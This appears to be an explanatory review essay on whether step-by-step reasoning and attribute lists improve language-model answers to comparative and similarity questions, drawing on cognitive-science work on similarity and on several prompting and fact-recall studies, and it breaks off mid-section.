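# Do step-by-step reasoning and attribute lists improve language-model answers to comparative questions?

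## Comparative questions, prompt formats and what counts as improvement

Answering a comparative question means relating two or more items, such as deciding which of two rivers is longer, which of two animals is more like a third, or which word in a group does not belong. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can reply with the answer alone, or it can first write a chain of thought (reasoning that leads up to the answer) or an attribute list (features or values for each item, written before any comparison). This extra writing could help, as looking up the lengths of both rivers would help a person, but whether it does depends on the kind of question, how much the model already reasons without being asked, and what counts as a better answer.

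### Three kinds of question

The simplest comparative questions concern a measurable quantity. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds a set of tests from questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?", covering ten attributes that include atomic number, stadium capacity and the hotness of peppers. The public database Wikidata holds a figure for each item, so every pair has one correct answer. The wording also specifies which attribute to compare. A model needs only two numbers and a comparison, so when it answers wrongly, an experimenter can ask for each number separately to see whether the numbers or the comparison was wrong.

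Some comparisons on a single attribute are less clear-cut. *Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs* (Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert, 2024) covers both numerical attributes, such as river length, and graded perceptual ones, such as sweetness. "Does banana taste sweeter than chicken?" is as definite about its attribute as a question about river length, but the answer can't be looked up in the same way. *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert, 2023) took its ground truth from twelve assessors who had trained for 55 hours and then scored 590 foods on six aspects of taste. It seems fair to call an answer correct if it matches such a panel's scores, as long as the standard is understood to be human judgement.

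A similarity-ranking question, such as whether a whale is more like a shark or a cow, doesn't specify which attributes to compare. A whale resembles a shark in outline and habitat, but a cow in how it breathes and feeds its young. The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought this openness made the whole notion of similarity unworkable. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) illustrates his objection with an example: if Mary says that John is similar to Bill, her listener learns almost nothing until she adds that both are keen chess players. One can always find more properties that two things share (a whale and a teaspoon both weigh more than a gram, and both are on Earth), so their similarity depends on which properties count. The paper accepts this objection but argues that people use context to work out which properties count, and do so fairly systematically. In one experiment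 it cites, people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike when the context was pets than when they had no context.

The other options are part of that context. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. A second group saw the same list with Norway in place of Poland, and 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary.

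Odd-one-out questions usually present a set of three items, called a triplet. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as judging which item is least similar to the other two. One method is to compare all three pairs, find the most similar pair and choose the remaining item. Guessing is right a third of the time, compared with half for a choice between two items. The answer can change with context here too. Among pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, the odd one out is the dog if the vehicles are grouped together, or the canoe if the dog is grouped with the horse. When the context was a picture of a deer, people chose the canoe.

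Asking which pair is more different can produce the same answer as asking which pair is more similar. When Tversky asked one group which pair of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked another group which pair was more different, 70% also chose West and East Germany. Tversky argued that people attend more to common features when they judge similarity and more to distinctive features when they judge difference. His students knew the two Germanies better, so that pair had many features of both kinds.

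### One question in four formats

Experimenters usually write a prompt template, a fixed wording with slots for the items being compared, and vary the instruction around it. Here is the whale question in the four most important formats.

| Format | Instruction added to "Is a whale more like a shark or a cow?" | What the model writes before its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "Reply with one word." | Nothing |
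| Step-by-step request | "Think step by step, then answer." | A chain of thought in any form it likes |
| Free attribute list | "First list the main features of each animal, then answer." | Three lists of its own choosing |
| Fixed attributes | "First give each animal's habitat, breathing organ, body temperature, limbs and way of feeding its young, then answer." | The same five entries for each animal |

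A model asked to reason in steps may not mention attributes; it may, for example, reason from each animal's biological class. A model asked to list attributes freely must mention them, but its lists may not cover the same ones. If "gives milk" appears under whale and the shark's list contains nothing about feeding young, a reader cannot tell whether the model counted that as a difference or left it out. Fixed attributes solve this problem, but they let whoever wrote the template choose what to compare. The template in the table above, perhaps unintentionally, includes three attributes on which the whale matches the cow and two on which it matches the shark.

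For rivers, the only attribute worth fixing is length, so the fixed list is just two numbers, while a free list may include irrelevant details such as sources, tributaries and capital cities. Kumar and his co-authors distinguish a pairwise approach, in which a model compares two items directly, from a pointwise one, in which it scores each item alone. An attribute list in effect adds a pointwise step to a pairwise question. For rivers, the hope is that this step prompts recall, meaning that the model produces a stored fact it might not otherwise use. For whales, all the facts are very likely readily available to the model, and the hope is that it will weigh them as people do.

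Even a bare question needs careful wording. Kumar and colleagues began with a uniform template, roughly "should X be ranked higher than Y in terms of this feature", but dropped it partly because it was ambiguous. For example, ranking people higher by date of birth could mean putting either the younger or the older person first.

### Models that reason without being asked

So far the assumption has been that a model writes only what the prompt calls for. Many current models do more. In OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for developers, the maker of ChatGPT describes training its o-series models "to think longer and harder". A model trained in this way writes a chain of thought before its reply whether or not the user requests one. That setting is what "reasoning mode" means here; some providers call it thinking. (OpenAI also uses "reasoning mode" as the name of a switch between standard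 and pro processing, which is a different thing.)

A user can prompt any model to reason in steps, and the steps appear in the reply. Reasoning mode comes from training, and the provider's settings control it. Much of this reasoning is hidden. OpenAI's API does not return the reasoning text, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, returns either a summary or nothing. According to *Steering thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, Claude determines for each request whether to think and how much, and the developer's "effort" setting is only soft guidance. A simple factual question may get no thinking.

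This makes the direct answer, the obvious baseline, hard to obtain. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets reasoning effort to "none", though GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting. Prompting for a direct answer is also unreliable. Anthropic suggests the sentence "Answer directly without deliberating." to discourage thinking, but reports that in its own tests the sentence did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above. Even a one-word reply may therefore follow several hundred tokens (word fragments) of hidden reasoning. Both companies report the number of reasoning tokens, and a count of zero is much better evidence of a direct answer than a short reply is.

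The other prompt formats also mean something different with reasoning models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI advised against using the phrase "think step by step" with o-series models because chain of thought is already built in. When a reasoning model writes an attribute list in its visible reply, it may have chosen its answer before starting the list. Testing such a model with and without a list therefore compares two prompts that both involve reasoning of unknown length.

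### What counts as a better answer

Accuracy is the share of answers that match a known correct answer, so it suits factual questions such as those about rivers. When no answer is simply correct, researchers usually measure human agreement instead, which is the share of the model's choices that match people's. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calculates human agreement the same way as accuracy, with human annotations in place of the answer key. But the two numbers mean different things, because people disagree with each other. On the Austria question with Poland among the options, a model that gave the most popular answer would match only 49% of the students, and no other fixed answer would match more.

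Two further measures need no answer key. Order consistency, which Liu and colleagues call commutativity, is the share of pairs for which the model chooses the same item when the order is reversed. If $F(x_i,x_j)$ is the item the model chooses when $x_i$ comes first, the score for $N$ items is the fraction of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs with $F(x_i,x_j)=F(x_j,x_i)$. Internal consistency, as Lehmann and colleagues define it, is the share of pairwise choices that agree with the numbers the model gives when asked about each item separately. For example, if a model gives the Danube's length as 2,850 km and the Rhine's as 1,230 km but names the Rhine as the longer river, its choice is inconsistent with its own numbers.

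Order consistency limits accuracy. Suppose an experimenter asks about every pair in both orders, and the model gives the same verdict both times on a share $c$ of them. On each remaining pair it changes its verdict, so exactly one of its two answers is right. Overall accuracy therefore cannot exceed $c + (1-c)/2$, or $(1+c)/2$. A model with order consistency of 60% can reach at most 80% accuracy. One that always names the first item has order consistency of zero and accuracy of exactly 50%.

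Consistency does not guarantee any minimum accuracy. Suppose a model correctly puts the Danube at 2,850 km but puts the Rhine at 3,500 km. It names the Rhine as longer whichever river comes first in the question, and this choice agrees with its own figures, so it scores 100% for both order consistency and internal consistency even though both answers are wrong. If a model reversed the true ranking of a whole set of rivers, every consistency score would still be perfect and its accuracy would be zero. Liu and his co-authors note that psychologists have long distinguished consistency from accuracy, under the names reliability and validity.

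Greater consistency alone is therefore not an improvement, though the measures together can show where a gain came from. Lehmann's team also define numerical accuracy, the accuracy a model would have if it always followed its own numbers. When internal consistency reaches 100%, ordinary accuracy equals numerical accuracy by definition. So a format that gets a model to follow the lengths it already gives can raise accuracy up to the numerical accuracy, a level that direct comparisons fell short of in their experiments. Any further gain requires more accurate lengths.

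### How a list of attributes becomes a similarity ranking

For similarity there is no such obvious step from list to answer. Tversky proposed one. When people face a task, he suggested, they extract from everything they know about an object a "limited list of relevant features", and then they match the lists. His contrast model gives the similarity of $a$ to $b$, whose feature sets are $A$ and $B$, as

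$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

Here $A\cap B$ contains the features that both objects have, $A-B$ the features that only $a$ has, and $B-A$ those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures the weight of a set of features. The nonnegative parameters $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much shared features raise similarity and unshared features lower it.

Let $\theta=1$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, and let $f$ simply count. Suppose the lists for the whale question come out like this:

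- Whale: lives in the sea, fins, streamlined, breathes air, warm-blooded, gives milk.
- Shark: lives in the sea, fins, streamlined, gills, cartilage skeleton.
- Cow: breathes air, warm-blooded, gives milk, lives on land, four legs.

The whale and the shark share three features. The whale has three that the shark lacks, and the shark has two that the whale lacks, which gives a score of $3-0.5\times3-0.5\times2=0.5$. The whale and the cow get the same score.

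Adding "has lungs" to the whale and the cow nearly repeats "breathes air" and provides no new information about any of the animals. But the cow now scores $4-0.5\times3-0.5\times2=1.5$ and the shark $3-0.5\times4-0.5\times2=0$. Adding "swims" to the whale and the shark instead reverses the scores, giving the shark 1.5 and the cow 0. Merging "fins" and "streamlined" into "fish-shaped" in the original lists also changes the ranking, with the shark dropping to −0.5 and the cow rising to 1. The choice and wording of attributes can therefore decide the ranking even when every attribute listed is true.

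The obvious fix is to weight features instead of just counting them. If "breathes air" and "has lungs" each get a weight of one half, the tie is restored. Tversky's data suggest that weights matter. He had 40 students list the features of twelve vehicles, from bus to sled, and another 48 rate how similar each pair was. A combination of simple counts of common and distinctive features correlated with the ratings at 0.72. When he accounted for how many students had mentioned each feature, the correlation rose to 0.87. Feature lists therefore carry information about similarity, and simple counts capture much of it. But he also warned that people may mention a feature often because it is easy to label or recall, even though it has little effect on similarity. A language model's list might have the same problem.

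No set of weights fully removes the difficulty. Goldstone, Medin and Gentner (1991), in *Relational similarity and the nonindependence of features in similarity judgments*, made the same change to two geometric figures and found that it affected how similar each looked to a third figure differently, so a feature has no fixed value known in advance. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of Tversky's model, argues that people pick out features by judging what resembles what. If so, a feature list already contains some of the similarity judgments it is meant to explain. The contrast model also describes people, and a language model that has written its lists may not combine them by this rule, or use them at all.

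If people attend more to the subject of a comparison than to the thing it is compared with, the weight $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, and similarity depends on direction. With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$, the original lists give a shark a similarity of 0.8 to a whale, but a whale a similarity of only 0.2 to a shark. Tversky found such asymmetries in ratings of countries, and 66 of 69 students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. A test of order consistency on the whale question should therefore change "a shark or a cow" to "a cow or a shark" and leave the whale in place. Exchanging the whale with one of the other animals creates a new question, so a different answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

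## Where step-by-step prompting has helped and where it has not

Researchers first showed that step-by-step prompting helps with arithmetic word problems, and the evidence for it is still strongest in arithmetic. Large experiments rarely examine comparative questions separately, but their results on other kinds of question suggest which comparisons should benefit from written reasoning.

### From worked examples to a bare instruction

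Step-by-step prompting began with worked examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems before each new one and wrote out the steps of each solution. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls, two cans of 3 make 6 more, and 5 plus 6 is 11. Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved 57% of the maths word problems in GSM8K with these examples and 18% with examples that gave only the answers.

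The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. Even for large models, the gain was tiny or negative on single-step problems. Comparing the lengths of two rivers is close to a single-step problem once both lengths are known.

Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps helped. In one variant the model wrote only a row of dots before its answer, as long as the equation the problem needed. In another it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Neither beat direct answers by much, so the benefit didn't come from extra length alone or from the mere presence of reasoning in the examples. The team took the reasoning-last result as evidence that the steps do more than activate stored knowledge. That seems right for arithmetic, but a maths problem states every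 number it needs, so the result is weak evidence about questions whose numbers the model must recall. One of their examples from outside arithmetic, "Would a pear sink in water?", is such a question. In its chain of thought, a pear's density is about 0.6 g/cm³, which is less than water's, so the answer is no.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and instead added "Let's think step by step". They then used a second prompt to get the model's final answer. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7%.

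The same sentence did not help with commonsense questions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on several unstated facts, the result depended on the phrase used to extract the answer. Adding the sentence raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with a phrase tailored to the format, but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with the plain phrase "The answer is". Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% almost certainly reflects replies that never gave a usable yes or no, and the 42-point gain reflects a fix to the answer format rather than better reasoning.

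### A survey of 110 papers and a test of 14 models

In published comparisons, chain-of-thought prompting has helped mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. For *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers on the same model and dataset. These papers contained 1,218 such comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points for symbolic tasks (those that a program could solve by manipulating symbols), 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. Across all other categories, average performance was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

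A survey like this inherits whatever its papers chose to test, so the team also ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves, without worked examples in the prompt. The averages over the models were:

| Type of question | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic, including formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge, such as school science | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
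| Soft reasoning, such as murder mysteries | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

Much of the gain on knowledge questions also came from mathematics. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, covers dozens of subjects from medical genetics to elementary mathematics. Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. About a tenth had one. Averaging the published figures over the 14 models gives a gain of about 20 points on the questions with an equals sign and under 2 points on the rest.

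The split was much clearer for some models than for others. Questions with an equals sign accounted for 94% of the total gain in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B, but only 10% in the older and smaller Llama 2 7B. The equals sign also depends partly on how the model worked out its answer, since it may appear only in the response. A chain of thought about rivers might well contain two lengths and no equals sign, and this test would count it as non-mathematical.

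StrategyQA is probably the dataset in this collection closest to comparative questions, because it has questions like the one about the pear. A chain of thought raised accuracy on StrategyQA by about 4 points on average but lowered it on CommonsenseQA by about 1. On StrategyQA, Mistral 7B, a small model, gained 10 points, while GPT-4o lost 1. Sprague's team weren't surprised by the overall gain, because StrategyQA was built to reward breaking a question into parts. Other experiments have found exceptions to the general trend, with gains in plain factual recall and losses on some perceptual and pattern tasks.

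### Planning and execution

To investigate why mathematics gains so much more, Sprague and colleagues divided the work into planning, which turns a question into a formal specification, and execution, which carries out the specification. The plan was a short Python program for a maths problem and a set of logical formulas for a logic problem. After a model wrote a plan, they had it either state the answer immediately or work through the plan step by step. In another condition, ordinary software executed the plan.

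Llama 3.1 70B shows the pattern clearly on GSM8K-Hard, a version of the word problems with larger numbers:

- Direct answer: 12.8%
- Plan, then an immediate answer: 15.8%
- Plan, then step-by-step work: 49.7%
- Ordinary chain of thought: 47.8%
- Plan, then a Python interpreter: 68.0%

The plan alone added only 3 points. Almost all of the improvement came from carrying it out in writing, and software did that better than the model. A plan helped more on the simplest deductive problems in one logic dataset, where Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 23.0% to 55.8% with a plan and an immediate answer, and reached 73.0% with a chain of thought. So a plan can help a lot when the hard part is setting out the conditions.

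This distinction is useful for comparative questions. "Which river is longer?" requires only two numbers and one comparison, so it involves almost no execution. If writing the lengths first raises accuracy, the most likely reasons are that the model produces better numbers or that it uses the numbers it has. The experiments on arithmetic don't measure either effect. Asking which of two countries has more people per square kilometre adds a division for each country, so the usual benefit of written calculation should appear. The whale question has no agreed formal version. A list of attributes gives the model something like a plan for answering it, but no rule for executing that plan.

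Sprague and colleagues also question small gains from chain-of-thought prompting because it uses more computation than answering directly. A fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for instance by combining direct answers to several prompts. A gain of a point or two might then disappear.

### The same question 25 times

In most of these experiments, models answered each question once per prompt. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked each question 25 times under each condition. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. They tested five models without a reasoning mode (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and three with one (o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

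Among the models without a reasoning mode, "Think step by step" generally raised average accuracy compared with an instruction to answer directly. The gains ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini (not statistically significant) to 13.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of the improvement disappeared on a stricter measure, which counted only questions that a model got right all 25 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gained 10.1 points, GPT-4o didn't change significantly, and the other three models got worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2 points, which means it got 34 fewer questions right every time.

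Both results can be true at once. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 25 times out of 25 and a hard one 5 times out of 25. If reasoning changes these to 24 and 15, average accuracy rises from 60% to 78%, but the model no longer gets either question right every time. Longer answers give a model more chances to correct a mistake on a hard question, but also more chances to make one on an easy question. Many river comparisons are presumably easy for a current model, so these new mistakes could matter more for them than for PhD-level physics.

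The instruction changed the reasoning models' average accuracy very little. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses took 20 to 80% longer, an increase of roughly 10 to 20 seconds. The other models took 35 to 600% longer, but their original response times were much shorter. The small effect on the reasoning models' accuracy would be expected if they were already reasoning under both prompts.

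Meincke and colleagues also included a condition with no instruction about reasoning and no required answer format. In that condition, even models without a reasoning mode usually wrote some short reasoning. Part of the apparent benefit of "Think step by step" therefore comes from comparing it with "Answer directly", which makes answers worse. Adding "Think step by step" to a bare question should help less than that comparison suggests.

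### Analogies: between logic and similarity

Like similarity-ranking questions, and unlike these tests, analogies require a model to decide which resemblance matters. To complete "caffeine is to drug as rose is to ...", a solver must first identify the relevant relation, as in a similarity judgement, and then apply it to a new item, as in logic.

In a 2025 conference paper, *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues studied two things that make analogies hard. The first was the distance between the subjects being compared. "Murder is to crime as gun is to weapon" is a near analogy because it stays within one subject area, while the caffeine analogy is a far one because it joins two. Five of Meta's Llama models all did better on near analogies than on far ones. Worked examples that named the relation before the answer tended to help with far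 analogies, though the effect varied between models and was reversed in Llama 2 70B.

The team trained small networks from scratch on artificial analogies to see why naming the relation might help. The symbols had hidden positions on a five-by-five grid and belonged to two groups. When the training data almost never mixed the groups, the networks failed on analogies that crossed between them, unless they first wrote a symbol for the relation. With that symbol, each step was familiar from training, even though the combination was new. If the same holds for comparisons, writing out attributes should help most with items that texts seldom mention together, such as a blue whale and Nelson's Column, though the study didn't test this.

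The second difficulty was interference from similar words. Consider two analogies at once: library is to book as stable is to horse, and story is to building as layer is to cake. Russin and colleagues showed "library" and "story" together in one panel and "book" and "building" in the next, in shuffled order. The solver had to work out which words belonged together, and the tempting pairs, library with building and story with book, were wrong. For the first two words of each analogy, $a_1,b_1$ and $a_2,b_2$, the team measured this temptation as

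$$s(a_1,b_2)+s(a_2,b_1)-s(a_1,b_1)-s(a_2,b_2)$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two words according to a standard language-processing tool. A positive score means that the wrong pairs look more alike than the right ones. People were slower and less accurate on problems with high scores, and the better Llama models also did worse on them.

Asking the models to write out both possible pairings before answering made their answers significantly worse. The team describes these trials as preliminary and gives no figures, so the finding deserves limited weight. Still, it fits the results for people, who did better when they spent more time looking at the correct pairing than at the wrong one. Writing out a misleading resemblance may give it more influence on the answer.

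Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, found a more striking failure. Their puzzles pair words with strings of symbols. In one, "square" goes with E K C, "rectangle" with E % K % C, and "circle" with C K E, and the task is to find the string for "oval". The intended answer is C % K % E, because an oval is a stretched circle, just as a rectangle is a stretched square. Other puzzles use attributes, so that an animal's number of legs determines the length of the string and whether it is a mammal determines the symbol. When asked for only the answer, Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, did about as well as university students on the basic version and on all the attribute puzzles.

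Claude 3 scored low in every condition when the team asked it to reason step by step. In one reply about the oval, it generated the rule that each string begins with the first letter of the shape's name, has K in the middle and ends with the name's last letter. Applying this rule, it answered O K L. The rule fails for the square, whose string begins with E.

The prompt may have made the results worse. The team capped responses at 300 tokens. After two initial runs in which Claude 3 ran out of room or started by answering earlier questions, they also told it to finish well within 100 words and answer only the last question. DeepSeek R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason, solved the oval puzzle after writing several hundred words in which it proposed rules and checked them against the examples. But this was a single puzzle, and R1 differed from Claude 3 in its training as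 well as in the length of its reasoning.

The prompts in the two studies also gave different amounts of guidance. The worked examples that tended to help the Llama models on far analogies showed what sort of relation to name ("Accountant is a kind of profession"), while Claude 3 had to find the relation unaided. This is a little like the difference between a fixed and a free attribute list, and it suggests that writing helps more when the prompt already points to the relevant attribute. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the studies used different models, puzzles and scoring.

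### When reasoning became a setting

In 2022, models mostly answered at once unless prompted to "think step by step", so experiments could test the effect of reasoning by adding or removing that phrase. By 2024, as Sprague and colleagues note, ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 were already writing out steps for reasoning problems, and companies then began to train models to reason before replying. To test whether reasoning helps, evaluators now mostly change a model's reasoning setting rather than the wording of the question.

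An evaluator can compare low and high reasoning effort on the OpenAI and Anthropic models described earlier, but can turn reasoning off on only some of them. The settings control roughly how much a model reasons, but not what it reasons about.

Gains in older models don't carry over directly to reasoning models. In 2022, PaLM's accuracy was 18% without reasoning and 57% with it, but adding "think step by step" to the prompt for a model that already reasons will not reproduce that difference. Asking for an attribute list can still change the answer, because it specifies content, such as habitat or length, that the model might not otherwise consider.

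## Recalling facts before answering

Written reasoning can also improve answers that need no calculation or deduction. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered Jitari Malla with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The question has no steps to work through, so the reasoning probably helped the model recall a name it had stored but could not produce immediately. If such failures are common, a model asked which of two rivers is longer might also do better after writing down what it knows about them.

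### The same model with reasoning on and off

The Nepal example comes from *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models whose reasoning mode could be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Switching the mode leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so it has the same stored knowledge either way. Without web search, each model answered 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, which fills in simple templates such as "Who is the author of X?"

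The team sampled up to 100 answers per question and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. Pass@1 is single-attempt accuracy. With 5 correct answers in 100, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. Pass@k for large $k$ shows whether the model can reach the correct answer at all.

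Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as $k$ grew. On SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k at some values of $k$. If reasoning only made a model give its occasional correct answers more often, the gap should shrink as $k$ grows, because repeated direct answers would eventually include them too. So reasoning produced some correct answers that direct answering almost never did.

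Pass@k would be useless for most comparative questions. A model that guesses at random which of two rivers is longer has a pass@10 of 99.9%. Pass@k could still be useful for measuring recall of the underlying facts, such as each river's length.

Gekhman and colleagues also checked whether the gains came from breaking complicated questions into parts. They summarised the effect of reasoning in one number, the average relative gain in pass@k weighted by $k$. If $p_k$ is a model's pass@k with reasoning on and $q_k$ its pass@k with reasoning off, then

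$$\Omega=\frac{1}{5050}\sum_{k=1}^{100}k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k}-1\right)$$

They found no evidence that $\Omega$ was higher for questions labelled as multi-step or requiring reasoning than for simple ones. Only about a tenth of the questions had such labels, so the estimate is imprecise. About half the weight in $\Omega$ falls on values of $k$ above 70, so $\Omega$ is a poor guide to what a user who asks once will see.

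### "Let me think", over and over

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens before an answer gives it more computation, regardless of their content. To measure this effect alone, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer. Compared with turning reasoning off, the filler raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

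To test whether the model simply works better in reasoning mode, for example because its training included more examples of that kind, the team added a condition in which "Let me think." appeared only once. The longer filler consistently did better than the single sentence, so the amount of computation mattered too. When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 with reasoning off and also gave a wrong year with one "Let me think.", but it correctly answered 2018 after the long filler.

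On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler increased with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. No length of filler fully matched real reasoning on $\Omega$.

On a single attempt, though, filler scored almost as well as ordinary reasoning. Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, only 1.7 and 1.5 points above filler. The comparison is rough because the ordinary reasoning scores come from a later analysis that leaves out a few questions. But it suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered less for single answers than the paper's emphasis on recalled facts implies. The evidence that content matters comes mainly from pass@k over many attempts.

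These results differ from those of Wei and colleagues, who found in 2022 that rows of dots did little to improve arithmetic. Part of the difference may be that arithmetic needs intermediate results, which dots can't record. Training may explain more of it, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained to write long reasoning before answering and the 2022 models were not. Prompting a model without such training to add filler may therefore not improve its answers.

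### Facts that lead to other facts

In its reasoning on these simple questions, the model rarely took logical steps. It mostly listed possible answers, planned searches it couldn't carry out, or stated related facts. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts made the answer easier to recall, much as thinking about a school can bring back a classmate's name. They call this factual priming.

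To test this, they used another model to extract the facts from each piece of reasoning and removed any that only repeated the question. They also removed statements that gave away either the correct answer or the one the original model had chosen. In the Nepal example, this meant removing the statement that Birendra was the tenth king but keeping those about the first nine.

They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the remaining facts, either in place of its reasoning or in the prompt with reasoning off. Each condition had a control with meaningless text of about the same length, so that extra computation could not explain the difference.

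The facts clearly outperformed meaningless filler in both conditions. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with a short list of facts worked as well as full reasoning and used far less computation. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model answered correctly with the list of facts but named the seventh king with filler of the same length.

The filter allowed a fact to mention the answer in another context, so the list could still contain a hint. A stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer lowered performance somewhat, but the remaining facts still worked considerably better than filler. Hints therefore explain only part of the effect.

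Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing an attribute list, because a short list of facts helped even when the model did no other reasoning. But the facts came from the same model's earlier reasoning, so a prompt that tells a model to list facts first may not produce equally useful ones.

### When the recalled facts are false

A model that recalls facts before answering may recall false ones. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in 100 pieces of reasoning for each question. They called a piece of reasoning clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was wrong. They left out pieces with no facts or with facts the checker couldn't settle.

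| Questions | Correct answers after clean reasoning (%) | Correct answers after reasoning with a false fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4 | 26.4 |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1 | 32.2 |

Much of this difference could come from the questions, since a model is more likely to produce both false facts and wrong answers when the subject is obscure. The team therefore compared reasoning with and without false facts on the same question. They fitted a line across questions to predict the success rate after reasoning with false facts from the rate after reasoning without them. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions; equal rates would give a slope of 1.

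This evidence is weaker than it may appear because some rates are based on as few as ten pieces of reasoning, and random error in the predictor flattens a fitted line even when the true rates are equal. A single bad start could also lead a model to both a false fact and a wrong answer without one causing the other. False facts probably do some harm, but inserting them into otherwise identical reasoning would test this much better.

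In simulations, selecting reasoning by the facts it stated improved accuracy modestly. Keeping only reasoning that stated facts raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and requiring all the facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same two steps raised it from 56.9% to 58.4% and then 59.8%. The simulations relied on a checker with web search, so a user can't get the full benefit by changing a prompt.

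### Stored but out of reach

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 13 models fail to recall facts that they have stored, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Two of the team also worked on *Thinking to Recall*, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the team gave it the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact. One passage said that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money "along with bassist", and the model had to supply the name Bobby Paterson. A second test ended the same passage with a question. The team counted a fact as stored if the model, with reasoning off, got more than half of its gradable answers right on at least one test.

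A fact counted as known only if the model, without seeing the passage, answered each of four questions about it correctly more than half the time. Two questions gave the band and asked for the bassist, and two gave the bassist and asked for the band.

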